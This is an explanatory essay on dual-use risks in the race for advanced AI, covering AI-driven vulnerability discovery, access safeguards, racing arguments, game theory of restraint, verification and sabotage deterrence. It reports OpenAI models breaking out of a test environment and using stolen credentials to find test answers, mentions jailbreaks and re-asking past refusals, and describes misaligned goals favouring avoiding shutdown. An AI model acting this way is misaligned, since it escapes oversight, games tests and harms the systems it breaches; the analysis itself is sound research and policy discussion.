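# Dual-use risks in the race for advanced AI among companies, financial firms, militaries and terrorist groups

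## What dual use means and who is pursuing advanced AI

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Machine tools are a standard example, since the same lathe can make parts for a tractor or a missile. Export law relies on the term. The summary of the main EU dual-use regulation on EUR-Lex, the European Union's online legal database, defines dual-use items as those that can serve both civil and military purposes, including software and technology. People who write about AI usually use the term more broadly, for any capability that can help or harm, whether or not the military is involved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* gives two examples. A system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also make harmful experiments easier, and one that helps defenders find weak points in software may help attackers exploit them faster.

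Advanced AI is dual-use in both senses. Companies, banks, armed forces and intelligence agencies compete to build or obtain the most capable systems, while terrorist groups try to use what others have built. This competition is usually called the AI race, because each developer or state gains by reaching a capability before its rivals do.

### Why AI is harder to control than a lathe

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from summarising a contract to writing software. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In September 2026, *Data Insights*, a running series of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second.

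The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a model. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, the model processes vast amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then adapts the model to particular jobs and teaches it to refuse some requests. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

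Everything the model can do is stored in that one set of weights, so developers have no separate weapons module to leave out of a civilian version. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but that does little when the dangerous skill is a by-product of a useful one. An example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which turned out to be extremely good at breaking into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company never explicitly trained it for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software.

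Then there is copying. A state that wants a second reactor has to build one, whereas a second copy of a model takes a file transfer. (Running the copy still takes chips and electricity, so it isn't free to use, only free to have.)

Harmful requests can also look harmless. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes how APT27, a hacking group that Google links to China, used Google's Gemini model to speed up work on a network management application. Any network engineer might ask for the same help, so someone who saw only the coding requests would have had little reason to suspect harm. But the application's settings, which sent traffic through three hops and supported mobile routers, suggested that the group wanted its traffic to come from residential internet addresses.

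### One flaw-finding model, three users

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something it shouldn't, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's developers do not yet know about.

Carlini and colleagues used a simple method to find zero-days. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote up what it found with a working demonstration. To avoid hundreds of reports of the same bug, the researchers ran many copies on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain one. A final copy judged whether each report was real and interesting.

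About a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model could also write exploits. It produced 181 working ones when given flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

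Nothing in this procedure depends on who is running it.

Defenders can run an AI model on their own software and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was designed for this purpose. The company kept Mythos Preview off general sale and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the US cyber-defence agency CISA, organisations with access mostly used the model to search their own networks. But finding vulnerabilities is now much faster than fixing them. When Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Patches can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in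 which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

Criminals can run the same search for software flaws and keep what they find secret until they attack. In May 2026 Google's threat researchers reported that a criminal group had very probably used AI to find and exploit a zero-day in a popular tool for administering computer systems. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, though the attacker still needed a valid login. Google warned the tool's developer before the group could launch its planned mass attack. The evidence that AI was involved came from the style of the code, which was textbook-neat and included an invented severity score and explanatory notes an attacker wouldn't need. The Spokesman-Review's *Hackers used AI to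 build zero-day attack, Google researchers say* adds that Google did not think the group had used Mythos or Gemini. If Google is right, withholding Mythos would not have stopped this group.

The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reported that one extortion operation targeted an estimated 62 organisations, with humans approving the AI's work. A month later, Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) described attackers using teams of AI agents to speed up intrusions. However, polls that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had suffered a cyber incident.

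An intelligence agency would rather its victims never found out they were being spied on, so a zero-day is most useful to it while the flaw stays secret and unpatched. Criminals, by contrast, tend to use zero-days fast and widely, because extortion requires them to contact the victim. Semafor reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was apparently using Mythos for offensive hacking, and Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, reported that Anthropic engineers were helping the agency build custom applications. These are press reports about a secretive agency, which did not respond when Axios asked for comment for its *Scoop* (2026) on the NSA's access to the model. When an agency keeps a flaw secret, the flaw also goes unfixed in its own country, which often runs the same software as its targets.

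### Access and safeguards

Most people use a frontier model through its developer's servers. The weights stay with the company, and the user sends requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. This lets the company apply safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, checking who is behind an account and closing accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps still sometimes works.

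With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. This lets hospitals keep patient data on their own machines and researchers study a model from the inside. But the developer loses control of the model and, with it, most safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring and bans no longer work on a downloaded copy, users can often train the refusals away, and the developer can never withdraw the model. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

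### Four ways to pursue AI, and what they cost

"Pursuing AI" can mean building a frontier model, adapting an open one, buying access to someone else's, or stealing or misusing it, and the costs of these approaches differ enormously.

Building an advanced AI system is expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts a roughly tenfold rise since 2023 in the cost of the most expensive single training run. These figures understate the total cost, because the final training run is only the last step. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments,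 artificial training data and models that were never released.

The sums have since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, and estimates how much computing power the five big American developers were using at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip:

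| Developer | Central estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Even these developers depend on others for chips and money. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers' building plans cost far more than their profits can cover, so they also need investors. A government hoping to develop advanced AI needs money, chips (which US export controls keep from some buyers), a power supply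 and engineers, and very few governments have all four.

Following the leaders in AI costs far less than leading, because a follower already knows which ideas work. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, according to Denain and Wu. In October 2026 its GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability that the best closed models had shown six or seven months earlier, on Epoch AI's measure. Z.ai has probably spent more since mid-2025, so the $216 million is not an exact measure of what that result required, but its budget is still far smaller than OpenAI's.

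An organisation can get close to the frontier by adapting an open model instead of training one from scratch. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skill. In its tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far through the attack as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model. AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that came with Mythos Preview.

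The usual way to get advanced AI is to buy access to it. Most models require only a payment card, but developers may also check the identity of customers who want to use the most dangerous capabilities. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for three tiers of access with fewer blocks on hacking work.

The last way includes both stealing the weights, which would give the thief the product of all that spending without any monitoring of its use, and abusing access that looks legitimate. Verdict's *Google's threat unit confirms first AI-driven large-scale exploit* describes attackers who register accounts automatically and cycle through free trials to use premium models anonymously. Competitors do something similar for commercial reasons through distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company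 MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

### Who wants what

| Actor | What it wants | Ways open to it | What it tends to keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Revenue, the most capable model, AI that speeds up their own research | A few build; many adapt open models or buy access; some distil rivals' models | Training methods and data, models in internal use, unflattering test results |
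| Financial firms | Better trading and analysis, lower costs, protection of their own systems | Mostly buying and adapting, though DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund | Trading strategies, client data, weaknesses in their systems |
| Militaries | Faster planning, logistics and targeting; cyber operations | Buying through contracts, adapting open models; the richest states could pay to build | Operations, capabilities, the limits of their systems |
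| Intelligence agencies | Sorting huge volumes of material, breaking into foreign systems, guarding their own | Buying or negotiating access, adapting, stealing from foreign developers | Targets, the flaws they hold, sometimes the fact that they use a model at all |
| Terrorist groups | Propaganda, recruits, money, help with planning attacks | Adapting open models, ordinary accounts, jailbreaks and other misuse | Identities, accounts, plans |

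Terrorist groups have far too little money to build a frontier model, so their access depends on what others release, sell or fail to guard. This is one reason the behaviour of a handful of developers matters so much to everyone else. Competition affects three of these developers' decisions in particular.

AI companies must decide how much safety work to do before releasing a model. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Tests and safeguards take time, and a rival may release its own model first.

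Developers must also decide what to disclose. Bengio and colleagues found that outsiders know little about how developers train, test and protect most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. Developers withhold some information to protect trade secrets and some to protect the public, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies.

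The remaining decision is who gets the model, and the choices so far have been odd. In April 2026 the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, was using Mythos Preview. Axios reported that CISA, which helps American utilities and other critical services defend their networks, did not have it.

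## The case for staying ahead of rivals

A person can think advanced AI is very dangerous and still want their own side to build it first. Some of the people who argue for racing also warn that AI could help someone kill millions. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries have the most military and economic power.
2. Rivals will build it whatever any one country or company does.
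3. A lead gives whoever holds it time to make AI safe, and a stronger position when bargaining with the others.
4. Slowing down alone is therefore dangerous, because it hands the lead to someone else.

Someone could accept all four points and still want everybody to slow down together, if there were a way to arrange it.

### The US government's version

President Trump wrote in the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. According to the plan's introduction, AI is like the space race, and winning matters because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits.

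The plan's main remedy is to build faster. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* lists the plan's priorities as energy, data centres, chip plants and the removal of "onerous regulation". The plan acknowledged that frontier systems are poorly understood and urged agencies to work on understanding and controlling them. But it left out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task better than a person, and the risk of losing control of it. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, told Time that most people in the administration thought the idea of AI rapidly improving itself was overblown. The official case in 2025 therefore rested almost entirely on power and on what China would do. Vice President Vance told an audience in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win anyone the AI future.

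By October 2026, safety concerns had become harder to dismiss. OpenAI's autonomous systems had escaped their constraints several times, starting with a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers usually reserve the term for AI far more capable than people.) According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force is meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests.

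Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the tech industry. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members.

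The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report to Trump, which makes the report due in mid-February 2027. According to press accounts of the charter, the report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get past safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Some Democrats in Congress doubt that the task force will achieve much.

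Clayton has explained the reasoning more fully than the plan did. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said in an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), adding that coming second would increase the risks from adversaries and that coming first would help the government deal with them. This makes safety part of the official argument for being first. Clayton has also rejected a pause. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton compared AI to aviation, where the government promoted flying and safety at the same time. Clayton thinks existing consumer-protection and liability laws can handle the harms.

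Support for the race extends beyond this administration. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told Time that trying hard to win was compatible with safety, since the point of winning was to have AI that works for people. But he also took the possibility of AI going catastrophically wrong "extremely seriously", which the 2025 plan did not.

### A lead for democracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for this view in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner thought AI could plausibly match human AI researchers by about 2027 and then speed up its own improvement, so that a lead of a year or two might decide a war. The essays compare this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology destroyed much of Iraq's large army while suffering few losses. Aschenbrenner also argued that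 a comfortable lead would give the leader time to get safety right at the most dangerous stage, which neither side would have in a close race.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to intelligence, and so on. A rival country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

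The case for democracies holding the lead is that autocracies could use AI for repression. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that AI may remove that need. Amodei worries about democracies too, since an army of drones might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. In an earlier essay, summarised by The Decoder, he would let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chip-making equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries and admit any country that meets the coalition's standards.

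In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei explained how a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. If it were two years ahead of China, it could take six months to make its own systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead. If the two countries were level, it would have no such time. A country can widen its lead by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its rival back. Amodei prefers to hold China back with export controls on chips, but admitted that the plan "may be futile".

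Anthropic now wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To get it, the company asks the US government to stop chip smuggling, close Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres and act against distillation. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Anthropic and the White House disagree about whether the AI race has an end. The United States could stop racing to the moon once it had landed there, but Anthropic thinks AI is a continuing contest for advantage. If Anthropic is right, a country that gives up part of its lead to work on safety will have to regain it, then repeat the process for the next generation of models.

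### The company version: a race to the top

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to itself. As the computer scientist David Bau (2026) describes it in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, a safety-conscious company should build the most powerful AI first so that it, rather than someone less careful, sets the norms. The alternative is a race to the bottom, in which companies release products as fast as they can regardless of the risks.

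A careful company builds a model good enough that competitors have to pay attention, then publicly commits to limits on itself. Amodei's favourite example, according to Fortune (2025), is that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, a promise to add stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Other companies followed, and they have a reason to, because lawmakers may target whichever company looks irresponsible. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this threat is useful even before any law exists. However, it works only among companies under the same government, so he doesn't expect it to work between the United States and China.

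This argument succeeds only if competitors copy Anthropic's caution more than they speed up in response to its products. Anthropic also has to stay careful while it raises and earns the huge sums that frontier models cost.

An obvious objection is that this argument is convenient for Anthropic, because it lets the company build and sell advanced AI while feeling responsible. Quartz described Amodei as a billionaire begging society to restrain a technology his own company is racing to build. The policies Anthropic asks for would also help its business. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a ban on distillation protects its models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's proposals would revive accusations that it wants strict rules to lock in its dominance.

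Amodei has answered parts of this. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* quotes at length, Amodei named AI companies as a major risk, called this "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say, and asked for more scrutiny of how they are run. By June Amodei wanted binding rules under which outside testers would check every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. Amodei based this proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Clayton also compares AI to aviation but comes to the opposite conclusion about whether it needs new law.

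The reply is fair but incomplete. A government with the power to block models could block Anthropic's, a risk the company wouldn't need to take just for marketing. But a rich company can pass tests that a smaller one can't afford. Costs that a company accepts alone are better evidence. Bau had also found the race-to-the-top argument "convenient", but accepted it after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when it could have sold it. That was one decision about one model, and Bau qualified the praise with "at least so far".

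### China's stated aims

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

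More recent Chinese policy strongly emphasizes adoption. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" policy, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its main targets are more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet those targets with models a few months behind the best.

Anthropic reports that strategists in the People's Liberation Army see "intelligentization", the spread of AI through the armed forces, as the way to catch up with the US military and eventually pass it. It also reports that the army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter controls on China, so this is an advocate's summary, but it is consistent with the white paper.

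### What would have to be true

A lead in AI will decide who has power only if the leader can turn better models into better weapons and a bigger economy before rivals catch up. Building factories, testing weapons and training soldiers all take time. The swordsmen in Amodei's example are three years behind, whereas Anthropic puts the current American lead at "at least several months". Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. A lead may also give little power over a country with nuclear weapons, which can still retaliate however poor its AI is. Some officials think that AI might let the leader disable a rival's arsenal, but that is a much stronger claim than that AI will be useful in war.

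Rivals will surely build capable AI whatever America does, since China has the money, the engineers and a stated policy of doing so. It is less clear that they will build frontier AI. Brookings contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest about $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Anthropic also says Chinese developers keep up partly by copying American models. If so, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them somewhat too, because they would have less to copy. How much it slowed them would depend on how well they could do without copying, and Anthropic calls their talent world-class. Supporters of export controls can't consistently say that nothing America does affects China's pace, because the controls are meant to slow it.

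Some evidence suggests that a lead allows time for safety work. With early access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. It is harder to use a national lead to make a powerful model itself safe, because every American developer also has American competitors. If Anthropic is two months behind OpenAI, OpenAI can't spend six months of a national lead on safety without risking being overtaken. Amodei proposes a law that binds all of these developers, but Trump has so far preferred a voluntary agreement.

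The bargaining half of the premise holds only if a rival that falls behind negotiates instead of spending more or sabotaging the leader, and if the leader wants a deal. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Trump said in September 2026 that he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI.

The argument that slowing down alone is dangerous is strongest when the race is close. A leader who is two years ahead can slow down alone for six months and stay in front, which is what Amodei proposed. A lead helps make AI safer only if the leader is willing to slow down at some point while others keep going. Clayton rejected a pause when American models were already ahead.

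## The case against racing, and whether rivals could agree to slow down

Opponents of racing mostly agree with its supporters that advanced AI could bring enormous power, but they think the race makes that power more dangerous for everybody, including the winner. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country that races faces three dangers: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI. Their argument is about a race between countries to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and it has less force against ordinary competition to sell better products.

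### Why the winner might regret winning

Developers shape a model partly by rewarding it for doing what they want. The reward depends only on what the model does, and many different goals could lead it to do the same thing. So a model can pass every test and still behave differently on a task unlike its training. Recent models can also often tell a test from real use. A system with the wrong goal could cause a disaster without being hostile, because extra computing power and nobody able to switch it off would usually help it achieve that goal, whatever it was.

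The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a small real example. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test they were taking. The breach is weak evidence about superintelligence, and Hugging Face caught and contained it without OpenAI's help. But the environment OpenAI had built to contain its models failed to do so.

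Nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though such AI could fail to gain much power.

Racing makes loss of control more likely because careful work takes time. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race leaves less time to solve the technical problem of keeping AI under control and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Caution is also harder when there are many developers, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each judge whether a system is safe to build and nine refuse, the world still gets the system if the tenth goes ahead.

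Racing also raises the more familiar danger of war. Military AI shortens the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and a nuclear power that was falling behind might be tempted to automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. A country might also fear that its rival's AI would soon find its submarines or shoot down all its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such tools, but a frightened government might strike before finding out whether he is right.

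Rendall and colleagues don't think a preventive war is likely now. Leaders tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction, and the two countries furthest ahead in AI both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise sharply if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

A race also concentrates power. Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead rests partly on fear of a permanent Beijing-run dictatorship, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. That dictator would have the same surveillance and obedient drones. If a government's lead were big enough to protect it from every foreign rival, its own courts and voters might also be unable to restrain it.

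The winner's lead may not last, either. Spies could steal the winning model, and better algorithms will eventually let others build something similar on ordinary hardware. With open-weight models only months behind in hacking ability, the winner might have little time to make its dominance permanent. Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China waiting while America builds superintelligence and then accepting American terms.

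Supporters of racing can accept much of this and still say that staying out of the race won't stop anyone else. Whether they are right depends on what their rivals are doing.

### Whether China is in the race

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a "race" could do harm even if no race existed, because the language encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. The idea of a race has since gained official support in the US. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 plan.

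In a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of them technology companies that would benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington keeps loosening its limits on chip sales to China.

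This evidence is decent, but it covers only what China says and does in public. Still, it fits China's recent emphasis on adopting AI. Chinese companies also give away the weights of some of their best models, which would be odd if China saw those models as secret weapons. On balance, China seems to be competing hard in AI without putting all its effort into reaching superintelligence first.

Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to start racing if they came to believe that America was about to build AI that would leave China defenceless.

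### When restraint is stable

This problem is a security dilemma, in which one country takes steps to feel safer, its rival feels threatened and responds, and both end up less safe, although neither planned to attack.

The table shows when two countries could escape it. Each country either holds back or races. The numbers rate each outcome, first for the United States and then for China. T is the rating a country gets by racing while the other holds back.

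| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **US races** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If T is 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both slowed down. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking them.

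If T is 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A country whose rival holds back now gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that holds back alone gets 0. The outcome depends on trust, and with these numbers a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

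T depends largely on how dangerous the winner's AI is to the winner. Suppose winning alone is worth 4 if the AI stays under control and −6 if it doesn't. Then T = 4 − 10p, where p is the chance of losing control. Once p is above 10%, T falls below 3 and mutual restraint becomes stable. (Losing control would hurt the other country too, which would change more of the numbers. But mutual restraint is stable whenever T is below the payoff from holding back together.)

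People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may also disagree about which game they are in. Leaders' beliefs are what matter in practice. Trump, who has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", seems to think T is high.

Fear of losing can also make a country less willing to slow down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In the stag hunt, if being left behind has a payoff of −6 instead of 0, a country needs to be about 88% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

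Inspections can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the earlier example with T = 4, suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing again. A cheat who is caught gets 1, so cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average, and restraint is stable if d is above one third. If racing alone were worth 10, d would have to be above 78%, so inspections must be more reliable when the prize looks bigger. Formal models of AI races add more players and rounds, but each side still needs to know what the others are doing.

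### What inspectors would have to measure

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium largely because nobody could verify compliance. Armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret. Whether that objection holds depends on what inspectors can see.

Chips are the easiest place to start. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and most end up in large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track them roughly as they track enriched uranium, with records of shipments and stocks and firmware that reports each chip's location. But the records would start out wrong, because smugglers have already moved uncounted chips. Outsiders would also need China's permission to count chips made and sold within China, since those never cross a border.

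Large data centres are hard to hide. A one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as a city, and satellite images show its buildings and cooling equipment. But the images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a site can switch from one to the other within a day.

An agreement could therefore limit the training runs themselves. The size of a run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the time they run. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If 100,000 of them run at 40% of full speed for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

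A cheat could reach the same total with 25,000 chips in about a year, and would have a much smaller site to hide. A cheat could also use more chips to finish sooner. In principle, all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could complete the run in about five days, so monthly inspections could easily miss it.

Limits on training runs could also miss the experiments that use most of a developer's research computing. And because algorithms improve, a limit that stops dangerous models this year may allow them in a few years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, reopening the argument each time.

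Automated AI research, in which models might design their own successors faster than people can follow, would be even harder to inspect. Much of that work consists of AI agents writing code and running tests, which looks from outside like any other software development. Inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on, which is what a developer most wants to keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that would read everything on site and report only whether the developer had broken the rules, though they call the idea speculative. Both countries would also have to trust the inspector, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

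A limit on hardware looks verifiable, at least if China and America both let inspectors in, but a limit on research itself does not yet. The hardware limit would be crude, because hospitals and banks use the same chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think threats could restrain rivals where treaties can't. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks runs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

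One argument against racing starts from what happens if one country builds superintelligence first. Its rivals would be at its mercy if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Rivals can't accept either outcome, so they will try to disable the project before it succeeds, which is far easier than protecting it. A country that expects this sabotage to work has little reason to try for dominance.

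They describe a ladder of attacks:

1. Spying on a developer's messages, phones and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or quietly spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

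They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Training runs often fail for no obvious reason, so sabotage could easily pass for an ordinary fault. Moving a data centre underground would be a poor defence, since it would take three to five times as long to build, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to damage by an insider.

Countries also need to maintain MAIM. They should make clear which actions belong on which rung of the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the Americans and Soviets agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They should also allow inspections, so that rivals leave ordinary commercial services alone.

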